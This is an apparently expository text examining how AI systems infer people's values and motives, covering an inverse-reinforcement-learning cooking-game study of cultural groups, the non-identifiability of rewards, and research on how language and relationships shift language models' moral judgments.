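The experiment used a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooking against the clock. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. A chef makes soup by putting three onions in a pot, and earns 10 points for delivering it. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The chef on the left can reduce this unfairness by leaving an onion on a square between the two halves, called the cooperation bridge. The chefs have separate scores, and leaving an onion there takes time that the chef on the left could have spent making soup.

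Each participant played three 60-second rounds. The other chef was always a computer program, though participants didn't know this. In Rounds 1 and 3, participants played on the easy side, and the other chef showed an exclamation mark to ask for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, they played on the hard side, and the other chef gave onions to a randomly chosen half of them but never to the rest.

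The researchers recruited 190 people who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, all living in the United States. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos as more interdependent than White Americans. In Round 1, Latino participants did share more, giving an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. White participants gave 0.14, or about one for every seven. The difference is about 0.4 within-group standard deviations.

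With a difference of that size, the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were the same. This is only a rough guide because the scores were far from bell-shaped. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average (0.28 for Latino and 0.21 for White participants), so many people must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. For groups of these sizes, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations implies that group membership explains only about 4 per cent of the variance in sharing.

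The two groups did not differ significantly after the first round. Round 2 could not test their generosity in the same way because the participants then needed help themselves. In Round 3, when they could again give help, Latino participants still tended to share more, but the gap was small enough to have arisen by chance. Participants who had received help in Round 2 shared roughly twice as many onions per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1, while those who had received none shared about as many as before. Since one minute with a generous partner clearly affected how much people shared, the difference in Round 1 may partly reflect what people expect of a stranger before they know how the stranger behaves.

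The groups also differed in gender, with men making up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. In a supplement to the article, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10 per cent more than women in Round 1, an effect twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. If men shared 0.20 more onions per soup than women, twice the raw gap between the cultural groups, the extra men would produce a gap of 0.26 × 0.20, or about 0.05, which is half the observed difference. If men shared only 0.10 more, it would be a quarter. Oliveira and colleagues say that Latino participants still shared significantly more when they controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the programs on the recordings without these controls, so the rewards in the "Latino" program probably partly reflect its larger share of men.

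The measure is also weak because it depends on how fast people cook. Someone who delivers one soup and shares one onion scores 1, while someone who delivers five soups and shares two onions scores 0.4, despite giving away twice as many onions.

### The learned rewards

The researchers trained the programs on Round 1 only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. Players shared the onion in 476 of these, or 16 per cent. Besides the programs for the two cultural groups, the researchers trained one program only on the pieces where players shared and another only on the rest.

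The programs trained on the two cultural groups both learned a high reward for having onions in the pot, which is the aim of the game. With that reward set to 1, the reward for the other player having an onion was 0.27 in the program trained on Latino participants and 0.08 in the one trained on White participants. It was 1 in the program trained only on sharing and 0 in the one trained only on cooking. Anyone can read and dispute these figures, an advantage over Delphi, where no single number gives the weight of a motive.

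The figures alone do not show that the programs learned values. Oliveira and colleagues point out that copying each group's average behaviour, without learning any rewards, would also produce a more generous "Latino" version. They think learning rewards is better because a program can apply them in new situations. The transfer tests are therefore the main evidence that the programs did more than copy behaviour.

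In one test, the researchers moved the onions, counters and players to make six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about the same number in one and more in two. The researchers gave the programs no further training and compared the reward each assigned to sharing an onion with the reward it assigned to cooking it. In every kitchen, the program trained on Latino participants favoured sharing more than the other program did. This is evidence that the learned rewards don't depend on one floor plan. But the test compared only the programs, so it doesn't show whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way in the new kitchens.

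In the other test, a program could keep its savings or give one unit of money to a poorer partner at each of 100 steps, while both had unpredictable expenses. The program with the "Latino" rewards donated more often. The researchers had decided by hand that "other agent has onion" corresponded to "other agent has the resource" and that "onions in pot" corresponded to "I have the resource", and they carried over the figures of 0.27 and 0.08 unchanged. The program with the higher figure gained more from its partner having money, so it is unsurprising that it donated more.

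No people played the donation game, and Oliveira and colleagues say someone should test whether Latino and White participants differ in it as the programs do. They also mention research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it as a local gift-giving tradition. People may likewise treat money and onions differently, in which case a reward learned from onions would be a poor guide to their donations.

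### Motives for giving away an onion

Different motives can produce the same recording of a participant sharing an onion. She might feel sorry for the other player, believe that people with an advantage owe help to those without one, or worry that the other player will think badly of her. She might also hope for an onion in return, or be trying to do what the experimenters seem to want, since the kitchen has a special square for sharing and the other player keeps asking.

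The programs can't distinguish these motives because the 18 numbers leave out most of the information that would separate them. For example, none of the numbers records whether the other chef has just called for help. If a participant shares only when asked, the training can represent this only through other features, such as a reward for the other player having an onion, so obedience to a request may look like concern for the other player. A Bayesian model's list of motives has much the same limitation, because the model attributes behaviour caused by a motive the designer omitted to something on the list.

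Some of these motives would lead to different behaviour in a different game. The researchers could remove the exclamation mark to see who helps without being asked. They could make the kitchen fair, which should matter more to someone who shares out of fairness than to someone who likes giving. They could also hide who left the onion, so nobody could earn thanks or avoid disapproval. Even then, a participant might share because she believes God is watching, or because she would be ashamed of herself if she didn't. To distinguish these motives from kindness, researchers would need to ask her, and her answer might not be accurate.

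The increase in sharing after Round 2 is also ambiguous. People who had received onions may have felt grateful, or concluded that sharing was normal in this game, or noticed for the first time how much an onion on the bridge helps. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not participants' beliefs or intentions.

A person's motive may not matter much if a program only has to be a pleasant kitchen partner. It matters more if the program has to predict what she will do when nobody is watching, or help people judge her, since observers praise a kind person and a calculating one differently.

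### How closely choices follow values

The choice rule creates a separate problem. When a person has only two options, sharing and cooking, the rule gives

P(share) / P(cook) = exp(β × (V(share) − V(cook)))

A researcher can therefore calculate the difference in value by dividing the logarithm of the odds by β. Suppose people share in 20 per cent of their choices, a little more often than in the real game. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39. Sharing is then worth 1.39 units less to them than cooking if β is 1, and 2.77 units less if β is 0.5. The behaviour is the same, but the smaller β implies that people mind giving up an onion twice as much.

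More recordings of the same choice would not separate β from the difference in value, because the two affect behaviour only through their product. Comparisons between groups are especially prone to this problem, as this invented example with three groups shows.

| Group | True difference in value | True β | Onions shared | Difference inferred if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.39 | 1 | 20% | −1.39 |
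| B | −1.39 | 0.5 | 33% | −0.69 |
| C | −2.77 | 0.5 | 20% | −1.39 |

Groups A and B dislike sharing to the same degree, but B's choices follow its values less closely and so come nearer to an even split. A researcher who assumes that β is 1 for everyone will conclude that B is more generous than A, and that A and C have the same values, although C dislikes sharing twice as much as A.

β may differ between groups. Savani and colleagues found that students in Mumbai chose what they liked best less often than students in California did, which is roughly what a lower β would produce. In a fast video game, β could also depend on how familiar players are with the controls. Oliveira and colleagues' method assumes that both groups' choices follow their rewards in the same way, so 0.27 and 0.08 are comparable measures of what the groups value only if White and Latino participants played about equally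 consistently.

A researcher can estimate β separately if she can find out what people want in another way. Savani and colleagues asked students to rate the pens first. In the cooking game, she could assume that everyone prefers a short walk to a long one and measure how reliably each player takes the shorter route to their own stove. This still assumes that people are as consistent in choosing whether to help someone as they are in choosing a route, and a player could easily take the shorter route reliably while being undecided about giving.

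### Why more observation is not enough

Researchers have known since the early days of inverse reinforcement learning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Even if a person always acts in the best way to get what she wants, her behaviour would be optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of them assigns zero to everything, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that makes the person's behaviour stand out as much as possible from the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero function, but it doesn't show that the chosen function describes what she actually wants.

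Armstrong and Mindermann prove a stronger result for people who do not always act in their own best interests. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is then the result of applying the planner to the reward:

p(R) = π

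They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner fits. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the person's actual policy. Observers could therefore know exactly what she would do in every situation and still be unable to exclude any reward function.

Suppose Carla shares every onion she picks up. She may want to share and do what she wants. She may want to keep every onion but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and share automatically. All three explanations predict everything she does.

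Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the strange explanations as too complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Turning "wants to share and succeeds" into "wants to keep and always fails" takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. A realistic account, in which the person likes to help but is forgetful, impatient and sometimes wrong about what others need, takes a longer program than any of the three. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong kind of explanation.

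The part of the argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the part about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, and they note that nobody has settled what counts as one. A practical engineer might also refuse to consider the possibility that Carla always defeats her own aims, and they would agree with excluding it. But they argue that Carla's behaviour alone can't justify this, so the engineer also needs what they call a normative assumption about what people want or how rational they are. They connect this with Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

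They add that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must share many of these assumptions. That is probably true of Carla, but it is less clear for the people who stayed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. Observers who called them foolish were in effect blaming a bad planner, while a fairer account would change the reward and the available options. A program that took its normative assumptions from those observers would also have attributed the behaviour to stupidity.

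These results are about rewards, and motives are even harder to identify. Even if researchers established that Carla wants the other chef to have onions, they would not know whether she wants this out of affection or a sense of duty. Behaviour can rule out some motives once an observer has made assumptions about rationality and seen the person in varied circumstances, but it can't single out one motive without such assumptions.

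### Whom the average describes

Oliveira and colleagues say that their programs acquire the altruistic characteristics of a group's average behaviour, but an average may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose 100 players each handle the same number of onions, and 80 never share while 20 always do. The group then shares 20 per cent of the time. If β is 1, a program that learns one reward function for everyone will infer that sharing is worth 1.39 units less than cooking, and will share one onion in five at random. None of the players behaves this way, because the program has modelled differences between players as randomness in each player's choices.

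The real players were probably less divided, but the standard deviations are large, so a single rate of sharing fits many of them badly. Some players may also have counted more than others. The researchers pooled the recordings by group, so someone who picked up 20 onions contributed twice as many examples as someone who picked up 10.

The averages also describe a particular set of people, recruited through three websites where people take part in studies or do small tasks for pay. Half were aged 28 or younger. "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there, which includes recent arrivals from Guatemala and families who have lived in Texas for generations. Many Americans would also describe themselves as both White and Latino. The researchers divided people by ethnicity based on their hypothesis. Gender predicted sharing better than cultural group did, so they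 could have trained a "male" and a "female" program on the same data and found a larger difference.

A system may wrongly treat a group's average as a fact about members who differ from it. If a program for a Latino neighbourhood expects generosity, it may judge a Latino resident who keeps her onions more harshly than it would judge a White resident who does the same. It may also dismiss a White resident's generosity as a fluke. In Bayesian terms, cultural context belongs in the prior, but a group difference that explains 4 per cent of the variance justifies only a slight adjustment, which the individual's own behaviour should soon outweigh.

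Dissenters also matter to the group because they often change its norms. A program that keeps learning from everyone's behaviour would follow such a change only after enough people had joined in. Until then, it would keep reproducing the majority's conduct, including its prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues recognize that their method could pick up stereotypes and discrimination. They suggest filtering what the program learns and does, based on the law or on the principles of the society where it operates. The filters would need a source other than the observed behaviour, and in a society that disagrees about discrimination, someone would have to choose whose principles to use.

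### Several value systems in one society

Some newer methods estimate individuals' values rather than a single average for the group. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much weight each individual gives to several values. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about speed or comfort, just as a player who shares an onion reveals little about whether she is kind or dutiful.

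A companion study sorts the members of a society into groups with different priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, first learn a separate reward for each value, such as safety or comfort. Each group then has its own set of weights, which add up to one. With two values, the reward for group g is

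R(g) = w(g) × R(safety) + (1 − w(g)) × R(comfort)

The program begins with a provisional set of groups and assigns each person to the one whose weights best match her preferences. It then adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the members better, and reassigns anyone who now fits another group better. It also learns a policy, or way of acting, for each group, so a minority can have its own instead of slightly shifting one shared by everyone.

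The program asks people to compare pairs of possible courses of action, rather than relying on watching what they do. They say which option they prefer overall and which better serves each value. Someone who dislikes the safer option can still say that it is safer, so the program can separate what they think safety means from how much they care about it. Behaviour alone would rarely separate the two.

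Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose values they had set themselves, so they knew the right answers. In a firefighting task, 15 simulated people had between them five sets of weights for professionalism and for saving lives at all costs. The program found four groups in most runs and five in the rest, and the weights it gave each group matched 97 per cent of members' preferences on average. In a driving task with three values, 28 simulated people had 14 sets of weights between them. The program sorted them into four to six groups and matched 91 per cent of their preferences. An earlier method that did not look for groups while learning matched 92 per cent in the firefighting task and 89 per cent in the driving task.

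Dissenters can still disappear if there are too few of them. To decide how many groups to use, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to minimize

(average error) / (1 + difference between the two most similar groups)

The average error is the proportion of preferences that people's assigned groups get wrong. The second term discourages the program from creating groups that are nearly alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society of 100 people has two groups, which disagree about 30 per cent of choices. Each group's weights wrongly predict 5 per cent of its members' preferences, except for one woman, for whom the figure is 20 per cent. The average error is 0.0515, so the score is 0.0515 / 1.30, or 0.0396. If she had her own group, with an error of 5 per cent, the average error would fall to 0.05. But her group would differ from the nearest one on only about 20 per cent of choices, so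 the score would be 0.05 / 1.20, or 0.0417. A lower score is better, so the program leaves her where she is and continues to misjudge a fifth of her preferences. If three people shared her views, leaving them in the larger group would score 0.0419, which is worse than 0.0417, so the program would give them their own group.

A designer could change the formula to protect smaller minorities, though a system that put each person in a separate group would need far more data from each of them. How small a minority deserves separate treatment is partly a question of fairness, but designers can settle that question without discussing it when they choose a formula.

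The method also assumes that people in a society nearly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field with such agreement. The assumption is riskier for duty. If one family thinks a dutiful daughter should earn good marks and another thinks she should look after the shop, the two may give duty the same weight and still prefer opposite actions. A program that assumes a shared meaning would tend to assign one family a lower weight for duty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose future work that lets meanings vary between people and weights vary with the situation.

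## Changing the language or the relationship: tests of context in language models

Large language models learn about people from text, a large share of it written by English speakers in rich countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined whose answers a model's answers resemble. They took questions about family, religion, trust, politics and moral principles from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults around the world, and put them to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which they call simply "GPT". They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

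For each nation, the researchers calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked people's average answers across all the questions. They then compared these similarity scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, which covers 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to be less like those of populations that were culturally further from the United States. A separate analysis placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

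A correlation of −0.70 means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. National income, whose correlation with similarity was 0.85, accounts for even more. Countries that resemble the United States culturally also tend to be rich, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. GPT also didn't answer just like an American, and on some patterns in the data it was an outlier from every nation.

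A language model's attitudes to religion or politics reveal little about how it explains people's actions. In another, more relevant task, Atari and colleagues asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". Its answers leaned towards personal characteristics, such as athletic or hard-working, whereas people in many societies mention family and social roles more often. A language model that describes the average person this way may also attribute her actions to her own traits and preferences, as in the independent model of agency. But Atari and colleagues didn't test how GPT explains people's actions.

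A model could give very American answers of its own and still make accurate predictions about other people. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports on research that compared models' estimates of moral concerns in different countries with survey data. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries, including the United States and Canada. So training a model on mostly Western text doesn't guarantee that its estimates will be accurate, even for Westerners.

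### The same questions in English and Chinese

A model trained on both English and Chinese text might show different cultural habits in its answers depending on the language of the question. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a 2025 study in which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested this by asking GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in both languages.

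Some of the questions measured whether the models favoured the individual or the group. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", and chose between pictures of overlapping circles to represent relationships with family, friends and colleagues. Other questions measured styles of thinking. In one task, which bears directly on motive, the models judged whether someone's personality or situation had caused their behaviour. Both models gave more group-oriented answers and paid more attention to context in Chinese than in English, where they leaned towards the individual and abstract logic. Morris and Peng found a difference in the same direction between Chinese and American participants.

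An act is poor evidence of motive when the situation explains it, as with the people who stayed in New Orleans. A model that tends to explain behaviour by personality in English and by situation in Chinese could therefore attribute different motives to an employee who shouted at a colleague, depending on the language of the complaint.

Lu, Song and Zhang also asked for advice about two insurance slogans, one promising security for "your future" and the other for "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English. Telling the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person, an example of a persona prompt, also shifted their answers noticeably towards the Chinese pattern.

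Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute that models have stable cultural tendencies. They point out that the original study used only two models and between 4 and 12 questions per task. They tested eight models (newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, plus Claude, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen), with 30 to 60 questions in each of four main experiments. They found no significant overall effect of language in any of the four experiments.

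Sun and Wang report seven significant effects of language in individual models across the four experiments. Testing eight models in four experiments gave 32 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Three of the seven effects were in the task about personality and situation, and two of those three were in GPT and ERNIE, the pair that Lu, Song and Zhang had tested. But the models' effects appeared in some tasks and not others, and no model showed a consistent cultural pattern.

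The experiment on personality and situation has a more serious problem. Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. In the original study, such an instruction moved English answers towards Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference they were looking for. Sun and Wang also required the models to give reasons, and had to write their own questions because Lu, Song and Zhang had not released theirs. The journal that published the original study declined to publish the critique, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

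The original study gives reasonable evidence that the language of a question changed two models' answers on particular tasks. Sun and Wang's results make it risky to expect the same effect in other models, or in the same model on another task. Sun and Wang also object that a questionnaire about collectivism assumes the respondent has a sense of self, which a language model lacks. That is a good reason not to call a model interdependent, but it matters less to the insurance company, which gets different advice from GPT in each language regardless.

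Translating a question into Chinese is an unreliable way for a designer to get a Chinese view of it. Even when a model does respond to the language, language is a rough guide to culture, since someone who writes in Spanish may live in Madrid, Lima or Texas.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Models' moral verdicts also vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its datasets, UniMoral, uses verdicts from native speakers of each language, so a model can score well in Hindi only by agreeing with Hindi speakers. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas originally written in Chinese and judged by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in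 Russian and English than in Chinese.

A low score in Hindi could mean that the models apply foreign values or that they handle Hindi badly. To learn more, Farid and colleagues had another model classify the ethical theories in the explanations given by their most accurate model, Qwen-3.5-27B. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most common kind in all six languages except Hindi, where the explanations put more emphasis on duty. They link this to research on the importance of duty in South Asia, although the Hindi explanations were also shorter and less accurate than the others.

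They conclude that language changes a model's verdicts much more than the moral ideas behind them. The evidence that the reasoning stays similar is fairly thin, because it comes from one model and a human expert checked only 40 of the classifications, all in English or Hindi. Broad labels such as "utilitarian" can also hide differences that matter. Two explanations could both be utilitarian even if one includes the shame a daughter's divorce brings on her parents as a harm and the other includes only her own unhappiness. They would imply different motives for her staying married.

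Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, also found that verdicts changed while priorities stayed stable, using a more revealing design. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The difference could come from the language of the story or from the language in which the model reasons about it, so Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

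The study used 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum for personal quarrels whose posts were also used to train Delphi, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. For the nine models that completed every combination, changing the language of the reasoning moved the rate of condemnation by about 7 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story moved it by about 3.4. But for most models the two changes flipped similar numbers of individual verdicts, and for four of the nine, changing the story's language flipped clearly more verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas. Presumably changing the story's language makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, so the effects partly cancel out in the average.

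To see what changed in the models' judgements, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ β(d) × score(d)

P is the probability that the model condemns the author of the story. Each score measures how prominent a moral consideration d, such as care, loyalty or authority, is in the story, and β(d) is the weight the model gives that consideration. β₀ represents the model's general severity. If a model condemns half the authors in a set of similar cases, lowering β₀ by 0.4 reduces the share to about 40 per cent.

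The models' general severity changed far more between languages than their ranking of the weights, which had an average correlation of 0.88. Most models became more lenient in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep roughly the same priorities but apply them more mildly. The paternity test case is an exception, since the English reasoning emphasized equality and the Chinese reasoning emphasized loyalty.

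Barrett and colleagues found a different kind of variation between societies. In an equation like this one, it would appear as a difference in the weight of intention, which no adjustment to β₀ could reproduce. A system that only becomes milder in another language therefore hasn't adopted its speakers' view of what matters. Li and colleagues did not include intention among their considerations, so a model's weight for it might still vary with language.

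Something other than culture may explain the milder verdicts. The models' Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter reasoning. The instruction also told the models to be "a native Chinese speaker", so it assigned a persona as well as a language. When Li and colleagues asked for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

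They also had to change their list of moral considerations, because authority usually meant parents in the Reddit stories and institutions in the Chinese collection. Treating the two kinds of authority separately improved the predictions. Alfano had complained that moral foundations theory has no place for obligations to family, and here that omission caused a practical problem in measuring a language model.

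### Bribes and unstated circumstances

Some acts are harder to judge without knowing how well the local institutions work. A man who pays an official to get a building permit probably wants an unfair advantage if officials there issue permits honestly, but he may just want to build his house if they refuse to issue one until someone pays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of applicants are honest and want only what they are entitled to, while the other 30 per cent want an unfair advantage and pay with probability 0.8. If officials demand payment from everyone, honest applicants also pay with probability 0.8, and the probability that an applicant who paid is honest stays at 0.70. If officials demand nothing, honest applicants pay with probability 0.1, and the probability that an applicant who paid is honest falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23. An observer who isn't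 told whether officials demand payment has to rely on her own assumptions about them.

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether models make different assumptions in different languages. He used six models and nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers mostly live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot. The models read stories and rated how acceptable it was to do things like pay bribes, evade taxes or favour relatives. In a first study, with 48,128 ratings, the stories made the institutional issue plain. Ratings of these stories differed no more between languages than ratings of stories about private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

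In a second study, Powdthavee added stories that left the state of the institutions unclear. He measured disagreement by how much a story's average rating varied across the nine languages. The ambiguous stories produced significantly more disagreement than the private ones, but the explicit stories did not.

He had predicted that ambiguous stories would produce more disagreement than explicit ones. They did, but the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that ambiguity itself matters is only suggestive. The disagreements were also small. For the ambiguous stories, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 on a five-point scale, with the smallest values for stories about favouring relatives.

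Powdthavee also checked whether answers differed more between two languages when their speakers live under less similar institutions. Across all nine languages, they did not reliably differ more (the correlation was 0.16). Without Chinese, the correlation rose to 0.52 and became significant. He gives reasons for treating Chinese as a special case, including research by Haslett and colleagues in which models' answers in Mandarin resembled Western views more than Chinese ones, even with a Chinese persona. But he chose to leave Chinese out after seeing the data, and he says the test needs repeating with that decision made beforehand.

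In his explanation, the training that companies use to make models safe and consistent suppresses local assumptions when a story openly mentions corruption. The permit example suggests a simpler explanation. A story that says officials demand bribes gives every reader the same information, so their prior assumptions matter less. Explicit stories would then reduce disagreement even without suppression. Researchers could compare the two explanations by stating the circumstances in neutral words unlikely to trigger a trained response. If suppression is the cause, the disagreement should return.

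In either case, testers who spell out every circumstance may miss assumptions that affect a model's answers in ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a colleague's "gift" to an inspector will rarely describe the local civil service.

### When the hostages are your family

Relationships change what people owe one another as well as how likely they are to help. In 2011, the psychologists Tage Rai and Alan Fiske proposed that moral psychology exists to regulate relationships, and that people have four basic moral motives for doing so. Unity is the motive to look after members of one's own group. Hierarchy is the motive to respect superiors and protect subordinates. Equality is the motive to keep shares and favours balanced, and proportionality is the motive to match rewards to contributions. A woman might give money to her brother without counting it, split the rent equally with a flatmate,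 and divide profits with a business partner according to what each invested. She might offend her brother if she charged him interest, because she would be applying the wrong motive to the relationship.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, drew on this theory to test whether relationships change the decisions of language models. In one of their dilemmas, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model chooses between killing him and refusing. Sauter and Schirmer changed one feature at a time. In the relational version, the hostages are "your family". In the emotional version, their screams can be heard in a recording. The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.

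Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 basic dilemmas and up to three variations of each. They put every version to a model 60 times, using different question formats and swapping the order of the options, so that an accident of wording would not decide the result. Their main measure, the contextual preference shift, is

shift = P(break the rule | changed story) − P(break the rule | original story)

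If a model chose to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages were strangers and in 24 of 60 when they were family, the rate would rise from 30% to 40%, a shift of 10 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also counted how often a change reversed the model's preferred action. In this example the preferred action would stay the same, because the model would still refuse in most answers.

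They tested 22 models in November 2025, and nearly all became more willing to break the rule in every variation. They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The models' figures are based on the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

| Change to the story | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule spelled out | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
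| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Strangers replaced by family or friends | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

On these averages, relationships moved people most and models least. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond more to explicit justifications, while people respond to feelings and personal ties. The survey is too small to establish this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of relationships on people runs from 5 to 19 points. That range includes the closed models' average and overlaps widely with the intervals for the other two effects on people. The researchers also told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have increased the influence of emotion and family.

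The variations also aren't equivalent. Making the hostages family members keeps the number of lives at stake the same, while mentioning further crimes gives the reader a new reason to kill the leader, because the original story included nothing about what the gang would do next. A model that responds more to the version with further crimes may be reacting to the added information about the outcome, in which case its larger shift wouldn't show that it gives relationships less weight than people do.

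A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas and still respond differently to context. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, the highest rate of any model, but when the relationship changed, its shifts across the 20 dilemmas had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's shifts. The highest correlation among the six models that Sauter and Schirmer highlight was 0.43, and with only 20 dilemmas, even that could easily be due to chance. The models' average shifts also depended little on how strictly they followed the rules in the original dilemmas. Testing a model on those dilemmas alone would therefore reveal little about how it responds to a change in relationship, such as making the victim someone's sister.

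Of the human participants, 86 per cent were culturally European. Rai and Fiske's theory gives a reason to expect different results in other cultures, because communities may disagree about which relationships call for unity and which for hierarchy. The relational variations also test only a small part of the theory, mainly unity, because they make the person in danger closer to the decision-maker. To test hierarchy, researchers could make the hostage the decision-maker's employer or former teacher. To test equality, they could make the hostage someone who had once risked his life for the decision-maker.

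### How much a model should respond

Sauter and Schirmer found a way to adjust these responses. In a small Llama model, they recorded the internal activity that each original story and its variation produced, and averaged the differences. Adding this average difference to the model's activity made it respond more strongly to context, and subtracting it made it respond less, while scores on other tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. A designer could use the method to change how sensitive a model is to context, but it doesn't show how sensitive the model should be.

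Matching the average person is one possible standard, but Haas and colleagues (2026) call in *Nature* for a broader examination of moral competence. According to Sauter and Schirmer, this includes testing how moral decisions respond to various moral and non-moral considerations. A competent model should change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording or the order of the options changes. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over different question formats, but they acknowledge that they did not add morally irrelevant details to the stories for comparison. Some of a model's shift could therefore be a reaction to the extra text itself, whatever its content.

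Sauter and Schirmer also tell the model which facts matter, whereas in ordinary life someone has to find them in a long and one-sided account. Sauter and Schirmer cite Kilov and colleagues (2025), among others, on the need to notice what is morally important in such material. A competent adviser may also ask for missing information or suggest a compromise, but a model can do neither when its only options are to kill the gang's leader or refuse.

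Whether a fact is relevant can depend on what the system is for. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to ignore personal ties and apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to respond to them. The language of a story is a clearer case. If two people describe the same events in the same town, one in English and one in Hindi, the difference in language is no reason for different verdicts. If the story doesn't say where the events took place, its language may be weak evidence of the location, but a system could ask the user.

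Relationships are more complicated because they can affect both which motive a judge infers and how much that motive counts in the verdict. Suppose a man smuggles an illegal medicine into the country. If it is for his own child, love becomes a more likely motive and profit a less likely one. Two judges can both accept that inference, yet one might hold that love doesn't excuse smuggling while the other thinks a father is entitled to break the law for his child.

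The contextual preference shift combines these effects in one number, so a designer who thinks it too large can't tell which to correct. She could separate them by asking the model why the man did it as well as how wrong it was. Researchers have asked models to rate motives directly in whistleblowing cases, where an employee may report her boss out of conscience or revenge. The designer could also state the smuggler's motive and vary only the relationship. If the model still rated a father's act as less wrong than a stranger's when both acted from compassion, the difference would have to come from what it treats as permissible for fathers.

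## Reading a whistleblower's motives: people and language models compared

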